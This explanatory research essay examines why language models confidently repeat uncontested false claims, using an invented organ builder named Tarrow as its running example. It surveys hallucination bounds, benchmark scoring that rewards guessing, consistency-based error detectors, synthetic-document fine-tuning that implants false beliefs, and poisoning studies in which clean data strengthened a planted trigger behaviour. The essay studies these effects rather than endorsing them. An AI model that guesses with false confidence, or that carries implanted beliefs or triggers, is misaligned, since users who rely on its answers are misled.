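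Kalai, Nachum and colleagues reach a more general result by using the text generator as a classifier. In their hypothetical test, which mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones, the classifier labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that the model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice the classifier's error rate. The classifier does well when facts follow a pattern, as in spelling, so the bound is low. It fails on facts that follow no pattern if the training data left them out.

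For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound that also covers models that receive questions and may decline to answer. With at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- s is the singleton rate, the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N.
- E is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, which is 364 for a birthday.
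- N is the number of training examples.
- δ measures miscalibration. It compares the model's own output with real text and asks how much of each consists of statements to which the model gives a probability above a threshold. This is a much weaker condition than Dawid's, and it concerns the probability of producing a text, whereas the table above concerned stated confidence.

With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ. A model with no miscalibration (δ = 0) would therefore answer at least 18% of such questions falsely. The same theorem shows that some training method achieves an error rate of about 20% or less, so the bound is nearly as high as it could be. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.90, and the bound is uninformative. It is also uninformative for the capitals of countries, which appear often in training data and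 which models seldom get wrong.

The argument uses singletons, the facts seen only once in training, to estimate how much the training data leave out. The errors it predicts concern those missing facts, so it does not prove that models get once-seen facts wrong.

So the bound covers the error of a model that has learned nothing about Tarrow's training and invents the answer "Dresden", but not that of a model that wrongly answers "Leipzig" because it learned from, or just read, the only page on the subject. The proof assumes that every training text is true, so "Leipzig" would count as correct. Kalai and colleagues treat errors copied from training data separately, under the phrase "garbage in, garbage out", and give no formal account of them.

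Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the predicted relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They trained very simple models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 true statements about films. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration rose at the same time, which may be why the share of false statements rose more slowly than the share of facts seen once. The pattern also held when they fine-tuned T5 and GPT-2, two small, older transformers, on invented biographies.

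Miao and Kearns found that they could reduce fabrication by making a model overconfident. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times towards the end of training, the smallest T5 model produced about 40% fewer false statements. Late repetition made the GPT-2 models worse, while early repetition helped them, though less than late repetition helped T5. They think repetition works by concentrating probability on statements in the training data, which were all true in these experiments. On real text, repetition would presumably also increase a model's confidence in any falsehoods among the repeated examples.

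A low singleton rate doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Books and articles usually get many mentions, in reference lists, on their authors' websites and in library catalogues, yet models became notorious for inventing them. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that a neural network is worse than a database at storing titles.

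### Why further training leaves the guessing in place

The bound applies to a model that has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it further, and the theory doesn't rule out teaching it to abstain. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers that replied "I don't know" to everything else would never invent anything. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes the same point against the popular belief that hallucinations are inevitable.

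Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how the industry grades them. They reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but might still rank an honest refusal below a passable answer that contained inventions. When abstaining earns nothing, a guess at Tarrow's town from 50 equally likely candidates still earns 0.02 points on average. Developers who choose between versions of a model by score will therefore tend to keep the one that guesses.

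A test can change this by charging a penalty L for each wrong answer. If p is the chance that an answer is right, the average gain from giving it is:

p − (1 − p) × L, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L)

Answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 50% with a penalty of 1, or above 75% with a penalty of 3. Even with the lower penalty, the guess at Tarrow's town would now lose 0.96 points on average, so abstaining would score better.

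Penalizing wrong answers does much more to stop a model from inventing answers than from trusting a source it shouldn't. A penalty encourages a model to abstain when it is in doubt, but a model that has read one uncontested page may have no doubt. The law that Kawada and Kellis proposed implied that a single page could leave a model 96% confident in "Leipzig". At that confidence, answering seems worthwhile under any penalty below 24.

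### How current models do on obscure facts

Researchers knew early that models are weakest on rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) linked a model's accuracy on a question to the number of training documents that mention the relevant subjects. Mallen and colleagues (2023) found that larger models improved mainly on popular subjects, and that retrieving documents helped most with unpopular ones. Both studies measured accuracy, which is separate from whether a model abstains when it lacks a fact.

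Kalai and colleagues examined this in 2026 with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. They tested four leading models of late 2025, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a consistency check. In the check, each model answered twice independently and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the model gave its first answer; if not, it abstained. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores and could be off by a percentage point.

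| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check | Abstained, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

With an ordinary prompt, three of the four models answered nearly everything, and two of those three were wrong almost as often as they were right. Stating the scoring rules in the prompt helped somewhat under a rule equivalent to a penalty of 1, raising GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But under stated rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four models were still overconfident without the check and scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

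AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, shows a similar pattern in a newer model. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 set a record on it in April 2026 with 57% accuracy, and had a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't answer correctly. GPT-5.5 therefore answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and declined to answer about 6%.

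These results make it hard to treat a model's willingness to answer as a sign that it knows. They are less relevant to pages like the one on Tarrow, because the tests mostly measure how models handle gaps in memory, and none measures how sure a model is after reading a single false source.

### Reading doubt from repeated answers

The consistency check in the table is a simple example from a large family of error detectors, often called self-consistency methods. They work by asking a model the same question several times, with some randomness in its word choice, and treating disagreement among the answers as a sign of doubt.

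Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the best-known version. It works in three steps. The system collects about ten answers to a question. It then groups those that mean the same, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall together, by testing whether each answer implies the other. Finally it calculates the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread:

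entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. If a model with no information on Tarrow answers "Leipzig" three times, "Dresden" three times, "Vienna" twice and "Hamburg" twice, the entropy is about 1.37. If it answers "Leipzig" ten times, the entropy is 0.

Semantic entropy detects invention fairly well. Detectors are commonly scored by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, while three rival methods scored between 0.69 and 0.70. It also beat simpler checks on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little else written about them online. Thin coverage doesn't in itself defeat this kind of detector, because a model that makes up details about an obscure person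 often makes up different ones each time.

Comparing repeated answers can't reliably expose a falsehood that the model has learned or read without any competing claim. If one page leaves a model 96% confident in the false answer "Leipzig", the chance that ten independent answers all say "Leipzig" is 0.96 to the tenth power, or about 66%. In most of the remaining cases, nine of the ten would agree. A page of the same kind with the true answer would produce the same pattern. Farquhar and colleagues state that they designed their method for arbitrary errors, and they exclude cases where a model is consistently wrong because its training data were wrong.

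In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much the limit weakens error detection. They asked models science and trivia questions and called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples were all the same wrong answer. They then tested detectors on these errors and on ordinary, inconsistent ones. The ranges cover four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and both question sets.

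| Detector | AUROC on inconsistent errors | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| A small classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy collapses here largely by definition, since self-consistent errors don't vary between samples and leave it nothing to detect. Its score can fall below 0.5 because some right answers do vary in their details. More surprisingly, as models in the Qwen and Llama families grew, up to about 70 billion parameters, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, while inconsistent errors became much rarer. Repeated sampling therefore misses a growing share of the remaining errors. Similarly, on SimpleQA, the consistency check left about a third of the errors in place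 for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and about two thirds for Claude Opus 4.5.

However, many self-consistent errors are probably unrelated to uncontested claims. Tan and colleagues do not know what causes them, but suggest common misconceptions or side effects of later training. A larger Llama model consistently gave the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model made a self-consistent error. If most of these errors came from false statements on the web, two models trained on much the same web data should share more of them.

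Detection improved when Tan and colleagues added a classifier trained on a second model's internal activity, which raised the scores on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. This works because the models get different things wrong. A second model would help much less with Tarrow, since an assistant that ran the same search would read the same page.

### Whether neighbouring facts support a belief

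A model can also give the same answer every time it is asked and still abandon it easily. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen3 model on 995 questions that it had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. They then gave the model a wrong answer to each question and said that several other AI agents had all chosen it. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one example, the model had correctly named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when told that the other agents had named him.

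They suspected that some of these facts were isolated in the model's memory and others had support from related knowledge. To measure this, they wrote about eight neighbouring questions for each of 2,000 facts. For a fact about Viana, a neighbouring question might ask about his career, or ask the model to pick him out from similar mathematicians. They combined the results into a score:

neighbour score = c × (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ)^(1/m)

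The first c is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and c₁ to cₘ are how often it answers each of the m neighbouring questions correctly. The exponent turns the product into a kind of average, so a fact with many neighbours doesn't score lower just for having them. If a model always answers the main question and four of its eight neighbours correctly, but gets each of the other four right half the time, the score is 0.71.

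Next they took only the facts on which a model had been perfectly consistent, ranked them by this score, and compared the top and bottom 35% in two pressure tests. In the first, other agents pushed a wrong answer or talked about the wrong person. In the second, the pressure came from posts, blogs, news or academic papers. The table gives the percentage fall in accuracy.

| Model | Peers, high score | Peers, low score | Documents, high score | Documents, low score |
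|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0% | 25.7% | 12.8% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 17.6% | 28.8% | 14.6% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 11.3% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 22.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7% | 28.3% | 11.8% | 19.3% |

Isolated facts were more fragile, by roughly 8 to 11 points. The gap showed no clear trend with size in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. But the losses are far smaller than the fall to 33.8% in the first experiment. Even when all six peers gave the wrong answer, Qwen3 kept 62% accuracy on low-scoring facts and 81% on high-scoring ones. The 33.8% figure seems to depend heavily on how the prompt presented the other agents. Having one correct peer among the six also helped a good deal, which fits the earlier finding that GPT-4 kept its memorized answer much more often when a single text supported it.

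The low-scoring facts were also more obscure. When Xu and colleagues had another model rate each subject's popularity from 1 to 10, the median was about 4 for low-scoring facts and 7 for high-scoring ones. The low-scoring facts were harder too, so the experiment can't separate the effect of missing neighbours from that of obscurity or difficulty. This hardly matters for judging confidence on thinly covered topics, because ten identical answers about an obscure subject are weaker evidence than ten about a famous one, whichever factor is responsible.

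All 2,000 facts were true, so the experiment shows how models lose true beliefs. If the result also holds for false beliefs, a single contradicting text might well dislodge the belief that Tarrow trained in Leipzig, because it would have almost no neighbouring facts in a model's memory. But nobody contests the claim, so a model never encounters such a text and the belief persists despite being fragile.

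### When the retrieved text does not settle the question

Retrieval should help here, since a system can look up what it doesn't know, but it also creates a new source of error. The search may return a page about the right subject that doesn't contain the answer. A page might describe Tarrow's organs in detail and leave out where he trained. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), Joren and colleagues distinguished text that allows a definite answer from text that doesn't. They found that models often answered wrongly when they should have abstained, and that adding text could make them abstain less even when the text was insufficient.

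*I Don't Know* (May 2026), a small study, found that retrieval systems gave confident answers more often when the text they received was incomplete than when it was irrelevant. It put 30 questions to systems built on a GPT model and a Mistral model. The basic GPT system answered 22 questions confidently when the text was relevant and 19 when it was incomplete, while the Mistral system's confident answers fell from 19 to 8. When the text was irrelevant, both almost always replied that they didn't know. Across four versions of each system, the GPT model did so 114 times out of 120 and the Mistral model every time.

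So these systems could recognize when a page was on the wrong subject. The GPT system had trouble when the page was on the right subject but lacked the answer, which is when a confident tone is most likely to mislead a reader. Some of its 19 confident answers may have been correct, since they could have been in the model's training data. The test is also too small to give reliable rates.

Adding a step in which the GPT system reflected on its own certainty cut its confident answers from 19 to 6 on incomplete text and from 22 to 12 on relevant text. The step never replaced one answer with a different one in 720 runs, so it only made the system more hesitant, and much of that hesitation was on questions the text could answer.

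In Tarrow's case, the page states that he trained in Leipzig, so the text is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, which requires a text to answer the question but not to be true. A system that learned to abstain whenever the text was insufficient would therefore still answer "Leipzig".

General measures of uncertainty do not fill the gap either. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) sets out five conditions that an uncertainty measure should meet when the prompt includes retrieved documents. No existing method met them all, and none could reliably estimate whether an answer was correct. In a test on health claims, *URAG* (2026) reports that retrieval made models more accurate on questions they could not answer alone, but left their measured uncertainty unchanged. This is evidence against the idea that retrieved text always inflates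 confidence. But since the uncertainty score did not change when retrieval improved the answers, there is little reason to expect it to change when a retrieved page makes them worse.

### Signals that a subject is unfamiliar

There is good evidence that models can detect their own ignorance better than this account suggests. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model's internal activity and its replies when asked both help predict whether its answers are right. The classifier that Tan and colleagues trained on internal activity still scored at least 0.75 on errors that the model repeated every time. The reasoning version of Qwen3 abstained more often under pressure on facts with low neighbour scores. In the fact-checking experiment with invented people, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unsure" to most lies backed by one report when it had that option.

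A model's unfamiliarity with a topic could be very useful, because it is indirect evidence about coverage. A model has read a large part of the web, so if it has learned nothing about Edvin Tarrow, probably few people have written about him, and the lack of contradiction is almost no evidence that a claim about him is true. A model that drew this inference could state 54% confidence in the thinly covered claims of the opening example and 94% in the others, and would be calibrated in both groups.

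But a model can't use unfamiliarity to tell which thinly covered claims are false. Tarrow is equally unfamiliar to it whether the page says he trained in Leipzig or Utrecht. Unfamiliarity could keep the model from overstating its confidence, but the student would still have to look elsewhere to find out where Tarrow trained.

Low confidence also seems to make the problem worse. *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?* (2024) found that the less confident a model was in its own answer, the more it relied on the documents it was given. That is sensible when the documents are good, but overall, models relied heavily on them whether or not they contained the correct answer. When a subject is unfamiliar, models therefore seem to defer to whatever page they have, when they should be more careful about trusting it.

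Search assistants may reinforce this. Claude, for instance, searches when a question falls outside its training data, so it finds the page because it doesn't know Tarrow. Once the page is in its context, Claude has an answer and can lose track of its original reason for doubt. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may keep track of it better. A direct test would give a model two equally good pages, one about a famous organ builder and one about Tarrow, and ask how sure it is of the town where each trained. Each page would be the model's only source for that fact. If the model still takes its unfamiliarity with Tarrow into account after reading, it should be less sure about Tarrow's town.

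## How uncontested claims are learned in training

The page with the false claim that Edvin Tarrow trained in Leipzig could also reach a model through its training data, if developers collect the page for their next model. The model would process the page along with a large part of the web, but this makes training safer than a search only if some of those other pages contradict the claim.

### Why prediction does not separate true from false

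Training adjusts a model to reduce a penalty on its predictions. The usual penalty for each word is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose that a share s of the pages about Tarrow's training say "Leipzig" and the rest say "Utrecht". If the model gives Leipzig a probability of p and Utrecht 1 − p, then:

average penalty = −s × ln p − (1 − s) × ln(1 − p)

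The prediction loss is smallest when the probability a model assigns to an answer equals the share of pages that give that answer. If 30 pages give the town as Leipzig and 10 give it as Utrecht, the best prediction is 75% for Leipzig. If all the pages give Leipzig, the best prediction is 100%. The loss doesn't depend on which town is right, so only pages that give another town can lower the probability of Leipzig. Developers can reward correct answers in later training, but only on questions whose answers they know.

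The formula describes a model that has learned its data perfectly. Real models seldom learn a fact from one page, as Lu and Zhang found with small models, so a single page about Tarrow would probably have no lasting effect. The greater danger in training comes from falsehoods that many pages repeat and none disputes.

Truth could still have an advantage if true statements were easier to predict. The right answers to a set of sums all follow from the rules of arithmetic, while careless mistakes follow no rule. Krestnikov (2026) tested this idea in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the correct solution's share of the total probability the model gave to it and every wrong solution his error generator could produce.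 A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solutions received 59.0% of the probability when the errors were random. When all the errors on a type of problem came from one consistent false rule, the correct solutions received 48.8%, and the small shortfall from 50% arose mainly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. So the model favored the truth modestly over scattered mistakes, but not over a consistent falsehood. The pattern was the same in models of up to 3 billion parameters. The one exception was a false rule of a different design, which the model did favor somewhat less than the truth, and Krestnikov could not explain it.

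The model preferred a consistent falsehood much more often once it made up most of the data. It chose the falsehood over the truth in 72% of the pairs Krestnikov compared when the falsehood made up 60% of the data, and in 90% of pairs when it made up 80%. Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing names consistently, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". After training on equal numbers of real and altered paragraphs, the models showed no preference for the real ones.

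These models are small, and most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where true statements are most likely to be easier to predict than false ones. No rule determines the town where an organ builder trained, so even the modest advantage that truth has over random errors may not extend to facts like this.

### Implanting false facts

Researchers have tested what happens when a model is trained on many documents that agree on a falsehood. In April 2025, Wang, Griffin and colleagues published a method for this called synthetic document fine-tuning, which gives a finished model further training on such documents. They wanted to use it for safety research, for example to make a model believe it was in a situation that researchers could not stage. Slocum and colleagues improved the method and tested how deeply models believed the false claims.

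The researchers begin with a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true, including background and consequences. A language model turns this description into thousands of documents, such as news stories, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers then train another model on these documents as if they were ordinary web text. In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents for each claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

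The synthetic documents all support the claim, so it is uncontested within the new text. The claims differ in how far the model's original training contradicts them, which makes the experiment a rough comparison of uncontested and contested claims. Slocum and colleagues used 24 false claims in four categories:

| Category | Example | What the original training data contained |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing about the event |
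| Events before the training data end | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports that he joined |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge that conflicts with the claim |
| Blatant errors | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | A great deal of basic science that conflicts with the claim |

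Asking a model direct questions would prove little about whether it believes a claim. When Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a false claim was true, it scored well on direct questions but poorly once they told it to scrutinize its reasoning. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which reports an attempt to replicate work by Wang and colleagues, calls measurement the core problem in this field because models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than a single belief that can be checked.

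Slocum and colleagues measured how deeply a model believes a claim in three ways: generality (use of the claim in indirect tasks), robustness to challenge, and internal representation. Some indirect tasks were several steps removed from the claim. For example, a model that believes bakers bake cakes at 450°F should allow for hotter ovens when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. In one robustness test, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense.

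### Which implanted facts models believe

After training on the synthetic documents, the models used most claims outside the blatant category in indirect tasks and usually kept them through four turns of debate, sometimes citing details from the documents to argue back. Claims that the researchers put only in the prompt were fragile, but the models also used them in indirect tasks.

Longer reasoning did not help the models either. When Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and told it to look for contradictions with its other knowledge, its belief in the false claims hardly changed. In one case it wrote that 350°F was the common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. Larger models believed the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones did.

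Models learned blatant errors less firmly. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but it still had its original knowledge and could identify the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a network's internal activity whether it is processing a true or a false statement. Ordinary probes, trained on general knowledge, usually labelled the implanted claims true and the real facts false, except for the most blatant errors. For a stricter test, they implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes on both kinds to find any difference that also held for a claim the probe had not seen.

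The strict probes detected the technical and blatant errors. They missed three of the five false events dated before the training data ended, and all of those dated after. So when nothing in the original training contradicted a false claim, the probes found no internal sign that distinguished it from real knowledge.

This supports the thesis, but the comparison has a confound. The real events from after the cutoff were newsworthy and often surprising, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and in the false versions the surprising thing usually had not happened. The model leaned towards many of these false versions before anyone implanted them. They were plausible as well as uncontested, and either property could explain why they were easy to implant.

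Plausibility clearly affects how well a false claim can be implanted. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. On most measures, this accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well the implanting worked. A model may give a claim a low probability because the original training data contradicted it, or because the claim is unlikely on general grounds. If a web page said that Tarrow had trained in Antarctica, a model might not learn the claim even if its earlier training data never mentioned him.

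The two categories of news events give the fairest comparison, since both contain conceivable events and differ mainly in whether the training data covered them. The uncontested claims were harder to detect here too, but each category had only about five claims. A better test would implant the same plausible claim in two models, only one of which was trained on text contradicting it.

A probe's success doesn't prove that a model disbelieves a claim, because the probe could have detected quirks of the synthetic documents instead. These documents used words that express surprise more often than ordinary web text did. Slocum and colleagues included implanted true claims to guard against this problem, but may not have removed it.

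In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) measured how often words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced in a model's internal activity while it processed a claim. After they trained Qwen3-8B on one false fact, these words still surfaced for other false facts but no longer for that one. Models trained this way also lost their ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river. If ordinary training has the same effect, uncontested falsehoods could also weaken a model's sense that a subject is unfamiliar, which might otherwise make it more cautious about obscure subjects.

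Sutradhar and Roger also found one way unfamiliarity helped. They trained models to treat any claim in a special part of the prompt as their own knowledge. This worked less well for claims about events after the models' training cutoff, which the models more often attributed to the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger think this happened because the models had no information about those events. A model may therefore track a claim's source better when the subject is unfamiliar, at least while the source is still in its context. Training on documents removes that advantage, because the model learns the claim but usually has no record of which page it came from.

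### How much false text it takes

In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, belief in a false claim typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and blatant errors needed more. Very few obscure falsehoods appear in that many documents. But most of the documents in the experiments contradicted something the model had already learned, so a claim about a topic its earlier training didn't cover may need fewer.

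When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with the same number of paraphrases of a single description, the models did about as well on direct questions but were much less likely to apply the claim in indirect tasks. So if a falsehood on the web exists only as copies and rewrites of one page, a model may learn to repeat it without reasoning from it.

These experiments concentrate a falsehood that ordinary training would spread thinly through a large and varied body of text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that such concentrated training leaves traces in a network that researchers can easily detect. Slocum and colleagues likewise found traces of the implanted claim in the model's activity on unrelated web text, although mixing ordinary pages into the training data reduced them. The experiments show that a model can come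 to hold a false belief deeply, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary training produces one.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) varied the share of false text in *Layer of Truth*. They further trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 facts, most of them well known, such as which animal runs fastest. Some of the text gave the right answer (the cheetah) and the rest gave a plausible wrong one (the tiger).

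| Share of the text that was false | Answers that matched the falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | More than 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

Another 25% to 35% of the answers typically matched neither version. Of the rest, roughly 7% to 14% gave the falsehood when 10% of the text was false, and 36% to 51% did when half of it was. The models therefore came close to reproducing the frequencies in the new text, as the formula for the average penalty predicts. Having already learned the right answers gave them little protection.

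The false text mostly replaced correct answers with wrong ones and did not make the models noticeably less decisive, so users would have seen no extra hesitation to warn them. A model usually kept the right answer about a given fact for a long stretch of training, then switched within a short one. Early in training, models could justify the wrong answer fluently, for instance by explaining that helium has four protons. The falsehood carried over only partly to other languages. When Churina and colleagues asked the same questions in Russian, the models gave fewer correct answers than before, but a larger share of their errors were unclear responses rather than the planted answer.

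In their results, common, concrete facts shifted more than specialized or time-specific ones, which counts against the thesis. If remembered facts protected a model from new falsehoods that contradict them, the common facts should have shifted least, because the original training data must have repeated them most.

This seems to conflict with what Slocum and colleagues found about blatant errors. One possible explanation is that a false answer about the fastest animal contradicts little else that a model knows, whereas a false law of gravity contradicts everything it has learned about orbits and tides. A belief's connections to other knowledge might then protect it more than repetition does, which would fit Xu and colleagues' finding that facts with well-known neighbours held up better under pressure. But the two experiments also used different models, claims and measures, and 52 facts are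 too few to settle the matter. If connections do protect beliefs, a model would still barely resist the false claim about Tarrow, because the claim contradicts almost nothing the model knows.

### When a denial does not work as a contradiction

A correction usually has to repeat the claim it corrects. In the earlier example, where fifty pages contain a bogus quotation and one page corrects it, the correction may give the model a 51st chance to learn the quotation.

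Language models are trained to predict text, so training rewards them for predicting each false sentence in a document, even when the document begins with a warning that its contents are false. A model could learn to predict those sentences only in documents with such a warning, or it could make them more probable everywhere, an outcome researchers have called negation neglect.

The evidence here is thin. *gabeorosan's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, describes some small fine-tuning experiments. Models mostly ignored a flat statement, placed before a document, that the document was false. They believed its claims significantly less when the framing attributed the document to a known fiction author or had a credible expert say it was false. gabeorosan suspects that these framings worked better because models have seen similar things in ordinary text. The post gives no figures, so the size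 of the difference is unclear.

If larger studies confirm the pattern, counting contradictions in the training data will overestimate how many claims are effectively contested. A page that says "Tarrow did not train in Leipzig" might do little to contest the claim that he did, while a page that says "Tarrow trained in Utrecht" gives the model a rival town to predict. Fact-checkers' articles could be weak in the same way, because they often repeat a claim and attack its basis without having another answer to offer.

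### Whether models learn which sources to trust

A model might not need a contradiction to reject a false claim if it had learned to take in less from unreliable documents. Nobody would have to build this in, because if texts of a certain kind usually agree with the rest of the training data, a model that learns more readily from them will predict better.

There is some evidence that models learn in training which sources to trust. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports that models trained on conflicting texts learned faster from formal texts with few spelling errors and favoured what those texts said. The preference was stronger in larger models. Li and colleagues traced it to consistency, because models tended to trust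 texts with features that were usually found in texts agreeing with most of the data. By changing how often texts with a given feature agreed with the majority, they could create new preferences and erase old ones.

This counts against the claim that training has no way to judge a lone statement, since a model could discount a badly spelled page about Tarrow without having read anything else about him. But the model learns the cue from agreement on other subjects, so it does little to identify an author who is careful but mistaken. The model would probably favor a well-written local-history page, and a dishonest author can also write formally and run a spelling checker.

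A later test by Slocum and colleagues was less encouraging. One version of their synthetic documents attributed the false claims to well-known and credible people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and a third removed every affiliation. The models believed the claims about equally in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered belief on some measures, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain.

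The two results may be compatible. Li and colleagues trained their models on conflicting texts, whereas the documents in each of Slocum and colleagues' versions all supported the same claim. Signs of reliability could help a model choose between conflicting claims but have little effect when the new text contains only one. Schuster and colleagues' finding about sources in the context is also consistent with this. An experimenter could test it by training one group of models on reliable-looking documents and another on unreliable-looking ones, with both sets making the same uncontested claim about an invented person.

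### Adding text that disagrees

The obvious remedy for an uncontested falsehood is to add accurate text to the training data. Churina and colleagues found that models gave far fewer false answers when most of the text was correct, which suggests that this remedy generally works.

However, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean text can sometimes strengthen planted behaviours that it should dilute. They did not study factual claims. In one case, the planted behaviour was answering in German whenever a certain name appeared in the prompt. A model trained only on the 5,000 planted examples never did this. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared, and never otherwise. In another case, adding clean examples raised the rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned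 responses from 6.7% to 15.7% under one particular prompt, but left it unchanged under an ordinary one.

The effect depended on a feature that the planted examples shared and the clean ones lacked. Clarke and colleagues suggest that, without clean examples, the behaviour could go with either that feature or the task in general. Clean examples rule out the task, so the model learns to associate the behaviour with the feature. Clean text on unrelated subjects did not produce the effect by itself.

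Something similar might happen with facts. Suppose a falsehood appears only on websites with a recognizable style, and developers add accurate articles in a different style. The model could learn to give the right answer in general but the false one when a prompt resembles those websites. The correction would then seem to have worked if developers tested it only with ordinary questions. Nobody seems to have shown this for factual claims, so the possibility justifies testing corrected models with varied prompts but not leaving accurate text out.

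For a claim like the one about Tarrow, somebody would also have to find out that "Leipzig" is wrong before developers could add a text that gives "Utrecht" instead.

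## False claims on topics where little else has been written

Developers collect a model's training data months before the public uses the model, but a search assistant can repeat a false claim within a day after someone publishes it. Most of the evidence about how this happens outside the laboratory comes from audits, in which researchers question public chatbots. A few people have also published harmless falsehoods to see which chatbots would repeat them.

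### How a data void forms

Search engines had trouble with data voids before chatbots existed. In 2016 Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, and the researcher danah boyd noticed people in online forums discussing how to capture search terms that hardly anyone used. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), boyd recalled that engineers had designed search engines to return something for every query, so at the time they never displayed a message saying they had too little information.

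boyd adds that a search engine also has no access to knowledge that exists only outside public, machine-readable text, such as the paper register that shows where Edvin Tarrow trained.

Golebiewski and boyd describe five kinds of data void. For each kind, the last column below gives a possible reason why a reader may find a false claim but nothing that contradicts it.

| Kind of void | How it arises | Why no contradiction reaches the reader |
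|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | People suddenly search for a name or place that was obscure the day before | Reporters have not had time to publish |
| Strategic new terms | Manipulators coin a phrase, publish pages about it and then push it into the news | Only the people who coined the phrase have written about it |
| Outdated terms | Writers drop a term while people still search for it | Well-informed writers now use other words |
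| Fragmented concepts | Manipulators separate related ideas, so that each political camp has its own search terms | The contradicting pages use the other camp's terms |
| Problematic queries | A disturbing search term has long brought up bad results | Better pages do not exist or rank too low |

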